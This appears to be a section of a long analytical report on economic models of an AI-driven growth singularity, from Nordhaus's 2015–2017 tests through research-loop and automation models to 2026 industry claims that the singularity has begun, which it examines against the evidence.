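With an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant workforce, wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power 0.8. If output rises a thousandfold, wages rise about 250-fold, and labour's share of income falls from, say, 65 percent to 16 percent. Nobody in this economy is unemployable, so it would never reach Chace's singularity, however far it went past Nordhaus's. Conversely, if machines took every job while an energy shortage held growth at 3 percent a year, the economy would reach Chace's singularity without reaching Nordhaus's.

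High wages depend on people remaining at least slightly different from machines. Nordhaus also tried a version with two kinds of worker, in which information capital replaces unskilled workers perfectly. Their wages then fall along with the price of computers, and if the state pays them an income, they leave the labour market. He compared them to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were well paid until adding machines made their skill useless to employers. Skilled workers' wages would explode. Chace's outcome, the end of paid work, can therefore occur in Nordhaus's model for unskilled workers.

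He also considered the opposite case, in which computers replace doctors, professors and central bankers but people are still needed to plug in the machines. Skilled people would then take unskilled jobs, and earnings would be much more equal.

Nordhaus gave a better answer to the Luddite-fallacy charge than Chace had. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes labour from the calculation. New kinds of work have so far appeared as fast as old ones vanished, but he argued that if superintelligent machines took over automation itself, they could automate new work faster than anyone invented it. He called this highly speculative, and his equations don't include it.

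### The tests and their dates

Nordhaus wanted what he called a running scoreboard, so he asked what American statistics should look like if his kind of singularity were approaching. He defined its arrival as the point when growth passes 20 percent a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

The table lists the demand-side test, the six supply-side tests in the 2017 revision, and two more from the 2015 draft that Nordhaus later dropped.

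| Variable | Sign to look for | What the US data showed | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods whose prices fall fastest | Rising share of spending | Slightly falling share, 1929–2012; lowers growth by about 0.1 points a year | None |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Estimates from 0.5 to 1.3, depending on method and period, 1948–2014 | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peak in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | None |
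| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100 percent | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling by 0.2 percent a year in 2000–12 | None |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100 percent | Software, research and similar assets up from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012 | More than a century away |
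| Productivity growth outside information technology, as a sign of unmeasured gains | Rising | No general rise, 1987–2014 | None |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages (2015 only) | Falling ever faster | Fall slowed from 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2000–12 | None |
| Wage growth (2015 only) | Rising | 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s, 1.1 percent in 2000–13 | None |

Nordhaus counted two of the six supply-side tests in the revision as weakly positive, three as negative and one, the elasticity test, as ambiguous. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

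Nordhaus's conclusion seems right for the years he studied, mainly because productivity growth was slow and slowing. His dates are much less reliable. He got 2100 by extending the rise in capital's share since 2000 in a straight line. His figures also show a rise of about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and extending that trend puts the date roughly two centuries away.

The straight-line projection also fits badly with the model behind it. In the simulated economy, capital's share can climb from 35 to 80 percent only if output rises about 360-fold. For the share to rise from its actual 2015 level of about 40 percent to 80 percent by 2100, growth would have to average more than 6 percent a year, so people would notice an acceleration long before the end of the century. With output per worker growing at 2 percent, an elasticity of 1.25 would raise capital's share by only about a quarter of a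 percentage point a year, half the rise Nordhaus measured. Either the true elasticity was higher or something else was raising the share. He mentioned housing and measurement errors as candidates, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* adds the higher prices that firms with market power can charge, none of which has much to do with computers.

Nordhaus's test for hidden gains is cleverer than Kurzweil's defence that the statistics miss them. Businesses bought 77 percent of the information technology in Nordhaus's figures. If better software let airlines fill more seats, the gain would appear as higher airline productivity even if the statistics undervalued the software. Nordhaus looked for such gains across industries and found that only computer manufacturing stood out.

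For the part that consumers bought, about 2.5 percent of output, he supposed that the statistics understated improvement by 10 percent a year. He wrote that this would hide only 0.025 percentage points of growth a year, but 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 points. That is a quarter of measured productivity growth, enough to matter to an argument about the slowdown but tiny compared with growth of 20 percent.

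### What the tests could miss

The data in the 2017 revision end between 2012 and 2015, before large language models existed. Someone who read the article in 2021 could easily have thought that it assessed newer technology.

Most of the tests would also detect a singularity late, because they measure what firms have already bought and produced, which may change years after the technology does. Rising growth is a poor early warning because the singularity being tested for is itself a rise in growth. Nordhaus expected the displacement of labour to give people enough warning to prepare. That expectation is reasonable in his model, where computers improve at the same pace for 70 years, but much less reasonable if the pace can change.

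A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* used this kind of evidence to put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below one half, but objected that the tests use few data from a short period. They also thought the model made strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. Roodman's curve, by contrast, covers twelve thousand years but leaves out computers.

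One of Nordhaus's tests also appears to have the wrong sign. He expected the stock of capital to rise ever faster relative to output, but his own equation implies that each unit of capital eventually produces more and more, so the ratio should fall. He meant capital adjusted for quality, but even then the ratio would eventually level off. A falling ratio therefore doesn't count against a singularity in the way he supposed.

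### The scoreboard in 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson's group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, revived the idea in June 2026, when it launched a set of AI indicators. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab dropped the capital-output ratio because its direction is ambiguous, and the other two because they are hard to measure regularly. It added other indicators, including interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve.

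For each indicator, the lab estimates the level in 2010 and how much the series normally fluctuates. It then simulates values for the latest year as if nothing had changed since 2010 and compares the actual value with them. An actual value above 80 percent of the simulated values counts as mild evidence for explosive growth, and one above 95 percent counts as strong evidence. A value in the lowest 20 percent contradicts explosive growth. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026.

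| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labour productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
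| Contradictory | None |

The lab found "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Nordhaus found much the same pattern in data a decade older. Capital's share and the share of software and research keep rising, while growth and productivity stay near their usual rates. The lab gave its two "strong" ratings to series that it describes as continuing their historical upward trends. A series that keeps rising as it did before 2010 will eventually reach the threshold, so a strong rating need not mean that the rise has sped up.

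By chance alone, two or three of twelve independent indicators would be rated mild or strong. Six were, but this is less impressive because several of them measure overlapping things. Stanford Digital Economy Lab also changed its rating for interest rates between editions. It rated them neutral in the first edition, which was called the Takeoff Tracker, although it described them in both editions as elevated but not decisively so.

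Nordhaus wrote that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but the lab expects them to rise, since capital would earn more and people who expect to be rich have little reason to save. The lab's view fits Nordhaus's model better than his own remark does, because it is worth borrowing to buy a machine that produces more every year.

### Two literatures that seldom met

Nordhaus wrote that the standard discussion of the singularity in computer science had "no explicit economic analysis". The criticism is largely true of Good and Vinge, and true of Kurzweil if analysis means asking how far computing can replace everything else, but it is unfair to Hanson, who had put machine workers into a production function in 1998. Nordhaus listed the later version of Hanson's paper in his references but did not discuss it, and he listed neither Ford nor Chace.

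Nordhaus found remarkably little about a singularity in modern macroeconomics, where the standard models assume steady growth. Even Herbert Simon, a leading economist and a pioneer of AI, had not connected the two subjects as Nordhaus did. Simon wrote in 1965, the year of Good's best-known paper, that computers would be able to do anything a person can do. He also expected them to bring a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. Nordhaus thought the two beliefs hard to reconcile. Simon had assumed that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant, and under that assumption most of the gains go to wages and growth does not explode.

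Business writers adopted the futurists' idea of the singularity. ADP's review treats AI as an outside force acting on the economy and considers what a finance department should learn from it. The definition it quotes leaves out the investment that pays for AI and the slump that could end it. Ford was the exception among the popular authors because he argued that whether superintelligence ever arrives depends partly on the economy.

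The limited contact between them came mostly through blogs and private conversation. According to a participant in the forum discussion, people concerned with the long-term future had been talking about Nordhaus's draft since at least 2018. Hanson had replied to it in a post on his own blog, *Failed Singularity Model*. He wrote that Nordhaus had tested only one of many possible models but had set a good standard for the rest, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple economic model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

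## Growth models that join the research loop and the investment loop, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, two years after Nordhaus's first draft, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought the intelligence explosion into mainstream growth theory with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Charles Jones had introduced the standard equation for diminishing returns to research, and the three asked what happens to growth when machines produce both goods and ideas. Sandberg had already surveyed many models of a singularity, but according to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), most of them do not try to fit thinking machines into a standard economic model.

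Aghion and his coauthors treated AI as the latest stage of automation. Output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so doing more of one task cannot make up for neglecting another. If the elasticity is 0.5, the workforce is constant, and machines do an unlimited amount of every automated task, the tasks left to people still limit output.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling on output |
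|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 50 percent | 4 |
| 90 percent | 100 |
| 99 percent | 10,000 |
| All | None |

When 90 percent of tasks are automated, all the workers move to the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of each. Total output rises by another factor of ten because the automated tasks no longer limit it.

If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time without speeding up growth. Jones (2026) points out in his lecture slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that American growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year through 150 years of automation. The 2017 paper stresses such bottlenecks, but it also allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

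Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy connected these economists with the people who forecast AI. Davidson used growth theory to examine a forecaster's question, whether AI could make world output grow by about 30 percent a year. Economists also wrote for the forecasters. Trammell and Korinek aimed an early version of their review partly at technical readers outside economics, and by 2026 Jones was presenting his work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

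### Machines that make the goods

Trammell and Korinek separate the automation of production from the automation of research. For production, their simplest case is

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is how many machines one machine can build in a year. B is the productivity of a worker. Suppose A is 0.3, owners reinvest half of what the machines make, and one machine in twenty wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 10 percent a year, and output eventually grows at the same rate. Growth has risen once and stays there.

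If technology (A) also improves, the growth rate keeps rising. The number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. Output still doesn't reach infinity at a definite date, because the economy doesn't affect how fast technology improves. This is Nordhaus's kind of singularity, with an investment loop but no research loop.

Natural resources can limit growth to a single rise. If resources always receive 5 percent of income and the workforce is constant, long-run growth is

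growth of output = growth of technology/(1 − capital's share)

If technology improves by 1 percent a year and capital receives one third of income, the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year. If machines also take over labour's share, capital receives 95 percent of income and growth rises to 20 percent, though the economy could need many decades to reach that rate. If owners reinvest a quarter of output and a twentieth of the machines wear out each year, the stock of machines can grow by 20 percent a year only if it produces output equal to its own value each year, about three times what capital produces now.

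Economic growth can itself cause the automation. In a version based on Hanson's work, a machine able to do any job always costs the same. Firms start to buy it when

capital per worker > price of the machine × α/(1 − α)

where α is capital's share of income. If α is one third and a machine that replaces one worker costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. An economy that starts with $250,000 per worker and adds 2 percent a year will reach it in 35 years, even if robots never improve. General growth raises wages until the machines are worth buying, and the machines then raise growth. This supports putting the economy first, although the model assumes that somebody already knows how to build the machine.

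### Machines that do the research

Now suppose that machines do the research while people remain essential to making goods. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is again the level of technology and R is research effort. If society spends a constant share of output on research machines, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. The exponent on A becomes λ − β. If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates towards infinity. If it is smaller, growth fades unless the population keeps growing. Ord derived the same condition for software that improves itself, but here money buys the additional researchers.

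Trammell and Korinek report estimates of the ratio λ/β, which has to be above 1 for this loop to accelerate by itself.

| Field | Estimated λ/β |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 1/3 |
| Whole economy, corrected for a decline in researchers' average ability | About 3/5 |
| Semiconductors | About 5 |
| Efficiency of AI software | Above 1 |

With a ratio of one third, automating research raises long-run growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. With the corrected estimate of three fifths, it raises long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times the population growth rate. In both cases the increase happens only once and is far smaller than what most people mean by a singularity.

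The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The supply of chips was doubling every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply the number of virtual researchers by 64. If total research effort rose 64-fold and then stopped rising, with a ratio of one third, technology would improve fourfold before its growth fell back to the old rate.

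Machines may also not face some of the limits behind the historical estimates. A research organisation can add human brains only one at a time, and they communicate slowly, but it could build one larger AI system. It could also run many copies of its best researcher. Large models might work with combinations of ideas that no person can hold in mind. For these reasons, λ could be higher or β lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

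Other limits on growth could remain. If experiments must be run one after another, extra researchers eventually add nothing, and growth can rise only to a fixed maximum. Research may also depend on information that only a working economy produces, such as what employees learn on the job. Even a million brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce that information.

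The profitability of inventions also limits growth. An inventor profits from a patent only until somebody else produces a better version. If better versions arrive too quickly, investors stop paying for inventions, even when machines could make them. In an appendix to their paper, Aghion and his coauthors describe a case in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. An economy could therefore have the technology for an explosion without giving anyone enough reason to pay for it.

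### When the two loops join

If machines contribute to both production and research, each loop makes the other stronger. With a constant population, Trammell and Korinek use

Y = A × K^α

growth of A = A^(−β) × K^ξ

leaving out constants. The exponent ξ measures what machines contribute to research. Since the stock of machines grows with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the lower equation gives

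growth of A = A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic when ξ/(1−α) is greater than β. As machines take over production, capital's share of production, α, rises and 1−α shrinks, so even a modest research loop can make growth hyperbolic. The table shows how large α must be for this to happen.

| Machines' share of research | If λ/β is 1/3 | If λ/β is 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Above 97 percent | Above 94 percent |
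| 50 percent | Above 83 percent | Above 70 percent |
| 100 percent | Above 67 percent | Above 40 percent |

Capital's share is currently between a third and two fifths. Even with the pessimistic estimate for the whole economy, fully automating research would lead to hyperbolic growth if machines also did a little over two thirds of production. If machines could replace labour throughout production, any lasting contribution they made to research would be enough for hyperbolic growth.

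These are the main long-run results in Trammell and Korinek's review.

| What machines take over | Circumstances | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Machines keep improving | Keeps rising, with no infinite date |
| Production | Resources keep a fixed share of income | Rises once |
| Research | λ below β, growing population | Rises once |
| Research | λ above β | Accelerates towards infinity |
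| Research | Experiments cannot run in parallel beyond some limit | Rises once |
| Research | New inventions quickly destroy the profits of old ones | May rise or fall |
| Both | Most combinations | Accelerates towards infinity |

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, also distinguishes a higher growth rate from one that keeps rising. An economy whose growth rate rose from 2 to 20 percent a year and stayed there would undergo a larger change than the Industrial Revolution, but evidence that AI will raise the growth rate is not enough to show that AI will keep raising it.

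### A network of research sectors

The equations above treat technology as one quantity, although software research and chip research can have very different returns. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek addressed this in a paper that Trammell and Korinek list under its 2025 title, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* In the 2026 version, progress in one research sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research in every sector.

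In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take every pair of things that accumulate, such as software and computing power, and ask how much a 1 percent increase in one adds to the yearly gain in the other. The values in the table are invented.

| 1 percent more of | Yearly gain in software rises by | Yearly gain in computing power rises by |
|---|---|---|
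| Software | 0.7 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Computing power | 0.6 percent | 0.4 percent |

By itself, neither software nor computing power can keep accelerating, because its yearly gain rises by less than 1 percent when it grows by 1 percent. Software falls short by 0.3 and computing power by 0.6. These gaps represent diminishing returns. The links between the two can make up for them if

0.6 × 0.2 > 0.3 × 0.6

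The left side is 0.12 and the right side 0.18, so growth still fades. Suppose AI becomes more useful to business, so that better software brings in more money for chips and the 0.2 rises to 0.4. The left side becomes 0.24, which is above 0.18, and the acceleration sustains itself. For larger networks, Davidson and his coauthors use the dominant eigenvalue of the whole table, a single number that measures how strongly all the parts reinforce one another. Acceleration sustains itself when this number is above 1, which happens when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

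In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Automating 5 percent of other work is easy to imagine, but automating all software research is a much larger assumption, and the six years start only after that has happened. The result also requires the model's links to stay strong as technology improves far beyond anything in the data.

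The network model lets one test more precisely which side is primary, by removing a link and seeing whether the acceleration continues. In the invented example, removing either link stops it, so neither software nor the money it earns causes the acceleration by itself. If the effect of software on its own progress had a value above 1, software could accelerate even if it earned nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop that requires no progress in software and no new discoveries by researchers. More capable AI raises output, higher output pays for more computing power to train AI, and the larger training runs produce more capable AI. They add that "output" in their model can mean the revenue of a single AI company, so the loop can operate in one firm long before it is visible in national statistics.

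### Software first, or the whole economy

In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson expect software research to accelerate first and industry to follow. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved every year. Trammell and Korinek note that the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this gain in efficiency, which implies that λ/β for software is above 1. Better software also runs on existing chips, so it does not have to wait for new factories.

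The calculation looks less favourable if research also depends on experiments. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. They measure the return to research as

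growth of software efficiency/growth of research effort

Research effort grows about threefold a year if staff account for a third of research spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, and computing power accounts for the rest. This calculation uses the growth of all chips as a proxy for the growth of those used in research. Estimates of the yearly improvement in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold to 3-fold for the first stage of training alone, with the lower estimates being 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. For the whole training process, the estimates are 3.5-fold and 10-fold.

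| Yearly improvement in software | Return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

The evidence is therefore compatible with a return well below 1 or well above it. Even a return of 2.1 would not be enough if better AI added little to research effort. If AI researchers can't make progress without more experiments, the research loop can't advance until the investment loop provides more chips.

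Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also writing in 2025, expected the broad automation of ordinary work, and the investment that goes with it, to matter more for growth than automated research. Trammell and Korinek's results give them some support, since automating production raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, while the effect of automating research alone depends on exponents that economists can't measure well. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right, software research might accelerate first and contribute little to output until machines can also do other work.

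The two views predict different early signs. Broad automation should increase output, investment and capital's share of income as it spreads. Trammell and Korinek point out that a software explosion could leave hardly any trace in economic statistics until it was well under way. Nordhaus's tests are therefore much better at detecting broad automation than a software explosion. Because ordinary growth figures cannot refute the software-first view, its supporters need to offer evidence from inside AI laboratories.

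A software explosion might also never reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad ones that produce economic value. It is easy to check whether an algorithm has become faster, so AI can learn to speed up algorithms by trial and error. Much other work lacks such a test or suitable training data. So AI could become extremely good at improving AI while its value to a hospital or a building firm rose slowly.

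### The tasks that machines leave

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti use American history to estimate how much the remaining tasks, which they call "weak links", might slow growth. People and machines can replace each other within a task, but every task is essential to the final product. Jones gives the example of research, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

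Jones and Tonetti found that machines have become more productive at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines and workers had improved as they did, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This estimate is less certain than it looks because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

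Their model of the future contains both loops. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including research, and produce more ideas. Growth accelerates for at least 50 years, but slowly, until the last weak links disappear. The forecasts vary greatly with the assumptions and the version of the paper. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an early version, and Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a fast scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere".

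| Source | Scenario | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, quoted in March 2026 | Not specified | Output 4 percent higher by 2040; explosion perhaps detectable after 2100 |
| Jones and Tonetti, late March 2026 | AI continues past patterns | Growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, late March 2026 | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
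| Bayesian Investor, July 2026 | "Moore's Law Everywhere" | Growth of 13 percent a year by 2040 |

Jones and Tonetti marked their March version as preliminary and warned that the numbers might change. They do not rule out an explosion in growth. Jones concludes in his slides that it could happen, "but slowly!"

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because automation could happen much sooner than Jones considers. This challenges the most important assumption, the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti calibrated to earlier machines that could each do only a limited range of tasks. If AI can learn most tasks at about the same time, that history is a poor guide to how long the last weak links will remain.

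But the idea of weak links doesn't depend on those dates. Computers, for example, are everywhere, yet they account for only a few percent of American income, because their prices have fallen so fast that spending on them has hardly risen as a share of the economy. Someone who expects 30 percent growth has to explain how machines will by then do nearly all essential tasks, including the physical ones, since being extraordinarily good at many of them isn't enough.

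Weak links can also limit research inside an AI company. Suppose a program has two parts, both of which must run and each of which uses half the compute. If AI reduces the compute for one part to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, the total falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", since progress speeds up only until the part that AI cannot improve uses most of the compute. Someone who measured only the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

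### How long each round takes

Most of these models assume that improvements feed back continuously. Ord explicitly includes the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. His objection to a date at which a model reaches infinity applies to the investment loop as well as the research loop, since a company also needs time to earn money, buy chips and install them.

The earlier example, dA/dt = 0.03 × A², shows how much difference this makes. With continuous growth, A reaches infinity after 33.3 years. In the yearly version, A instead grows once a year by 0.03 × A², calculated from its value at the start of that year.

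| Years | Continuous feedback | One round a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.35 |
| 30 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 33 | 100 | 12.3 |
| 35 | – | 25.4 |
| 40 | – | 1.1 million |

With yearly rounds, A remains finite at every date, but it still passes a million only seven years after the continuous version reaches infinity. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a date at which A becomes infinite, but it does not rule out growth that keeps accelerating. A fixed growth rate also requires the assumption that each round eventually adds no more than a constant percentage.

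Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if rounds of improvement shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a limited time. The gain from each round matters much less. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, capability stays finite at every date, even if it multiplies by an enormous and growing factor each round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, capability becomes infinite by a finite date, even if the gains shrink in proportion to 1/n. In both cases the rounds must become almost instantaneous, which is hard to believe of any process that builds or trains something.

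Generation times differ greatly between the parts of AI development. Ord suggests that a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to design, while better methods for training a model take months. An AI system could revise the software that organises its own work in seconds, but it would probably run out of useful changes to make while the model stayed the same. Ord thinks even the fast exponential growth that could follow the acceleration would probably level off eventually.

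This weakens the case for taking any singularity date literally, including the six years in the network simulation. It also limits what people can learn from a few months of data. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would be faster than exponential, but that pattern could continue indefinitely without reaching infinity at any finite date. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training.

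### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his coauthors estimated whether the research loop was already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training computers. Under their condition, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of software efficiency on capability.

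They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many AI tests. They estimated that the loop could sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI had helped engineers implied an increase of about 9 percent per point since the introduction of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. They concluded that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

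A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. The 9 percent figure gives it about 0.6 of the required strength. An improvement that comes from outside the loop then leads to a further improvement 0.6 times as large, which leads to another, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ... = 2.5

If its strength stayed constant, the loop would eventually multiply the progress from outside inputs by about 2.5. Without growth in those inputs, progress would fade, which in Yudkowsky's terms means that k is below 1.

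The margin between 9 and 15 percent is too small for much confidence, given the evidence behind it. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026) in July, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They thought the most uncertain link was the effect of AI capability on the pace of software improvement. Engineers' reports are a poor guide to this effect, because someone who writes code twice as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

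The calibration also leaves out the investment loop, partly because the authors expect the larger economic loops to be slower. The estimate suggests that the research loop still depended on companies spending more on staff and computing power. They were still doing so in 2026, partly with money from selling AI, so the estimate does not show that AI progress was about to slow down.

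## Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun, and the evidence offered

Leading figures at five technology companies told investors, podcast listeners and finance officials that the singularity had begun or was close. Some cited counts of new companies, others cited mathematical proofs, and a few gave no evidence. During the same period, Cunningham's group estimated that AI's research loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

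### New companies as the sign

Stripe handles payments for more than five million businesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In a letter of 19 August, Stripe (2026) told its investors that it had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and had operated on that basis since. The founders, Patrick and John Collison, and their colleague Will Gaybrick called the term fuzzy and used it to mean a large change in long-run trends, above all in how fast people were starting firms. *Welcome to the singularity*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026), quotes them as announcing that the world had entered the singularity, which makes Stripe's working assumption sound more like a finding.

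The letter and the figures that Stripe gave Kahn contain these changes.

| Measure | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies incorporated through Atlas, Stripe's service for founders | More than doubled |
| New sign-ups to Stripe | Up 50 percent in a year, the largest rise so far |
| Revenue of the median new customer | 50 percent higher than for 2025's new customers at the same stage |
| New platforms starting to use Stripe | More than twice the rate of a year earlier |
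| Stripe's own net revenue, first half | Up 41 percent |

Median revenue is the most persuasive of these. A rush of new businesses would normally include many that sell very little, which should lower the median, but it rose by half. Revenue still overstates what an AI business produces. A firm that sells $100 of AI services and pays $60 of that to the company that runs the model has added only $40, and if both companies use Stripe, Stripe counts the $60 twice.

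The incorporations are weaker evidence. Atlas now accounts for over a quarter of all new companies in Delaware, where many American start-ups register. If Atlas reached a quarter of the total by doubling its incorporations, and the number made by other routes stayed the same, Delaware's total would have risen by only about 14 percent. If some founders switched to Atlas from another service, the rise would be even smaller.

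Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of national Census Bureau data, which found about 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed relatively flat. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person handle work that used to require staff. That may be right, and it would be a real economic effect of AI. But the number of one-person firms would also rise if people who had lost their jobs, or expected to, set up on their own, so the increase alone does not establish the cause.

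According to Stripe, businesses using its service took in $1.9 trillion in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. If all of that increase, about $480 billion, had been new output, it would have added roughly 0.4 percentage points to world growth, but much of it must have been sales that moved from other payment companies or from cash. Stripe acknowledges that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen*, from the newsletter MBI Deep Dives, contrasts Stripe with Adyen, a rival payment company. If the pace of the whole economy had changed, the change should show up at both companies.

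The letter does give one example of growth at the pace predicted for a singularity. The amount of text processed by OpenRouter, a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, had grown by 9 percent a week since January. At that rate it doubles every eight weeks, which is within the doubling time of three weeks to three months that Hanson calculated for the world economy after the next jump. According to Hanson, though, fast-growing activities like this one nearly always slow down before they change the whole economy.

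Stripe had a reason to present the moment as historic, because the letter also announced that it was buying OpenRouter, its largest acquisition. The Free Press Journal collected reports that put the price between $7 billion and more than $8 billion, about six times OpenRouter's $1.3 billion valuation three months earlier, in May. Such a price is easier to justify to shareholders if the singularity has begun. The Collisons had also raised the idea well before they had half a year of data. TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026) reports that they suggested in February that the current quarter might be the first of the singularity, in the same week that they arranged for investors to buy shares from employees.

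A public share offering was not the motive for the letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the letter, took it to mean that any offering was on indefinite hold, since the founders argued that a private company could manage such a period better. The newsletter ftav, in *The silicon god delusion*, was scathing about the letter's "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". That seems deserved for the dating, since nothing in the published figures sets 1 January apart, except that companies compare one calendar year with another.

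### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis said

Elon Musk wrote on X in January that "we have entered the singularity". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on a podcast in July, saying he had been waiting for this his whole life and thought it would be hugely positive. As reported by Kahn and the Free Press Journal, neither remark included a measure or a threshold. Kahn recalls that both men have talked about people eventually having to merge with computers. That idea is closer to Kurzweil's singularity than to any economist's, but nobody claims that such a merger has happened.

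Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". The metaphor places the singularity itself in the future, and his remark is compatible with almost any evidence from 2026.

### The pace of science as the sign

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more definite claim on 17 October, in a lecture to finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok. He said that "the singularity is here" and that convincing evidence had appeared during the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He cited AI's progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. He also described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure,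 and these allow still better AI.

Accounts differ on what Clark meant by "singularity". Kahn reports that he quoted Vinge and used the word for the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes it as the point where AI development outpaces human control. AI could meet either definition without meeting the other.

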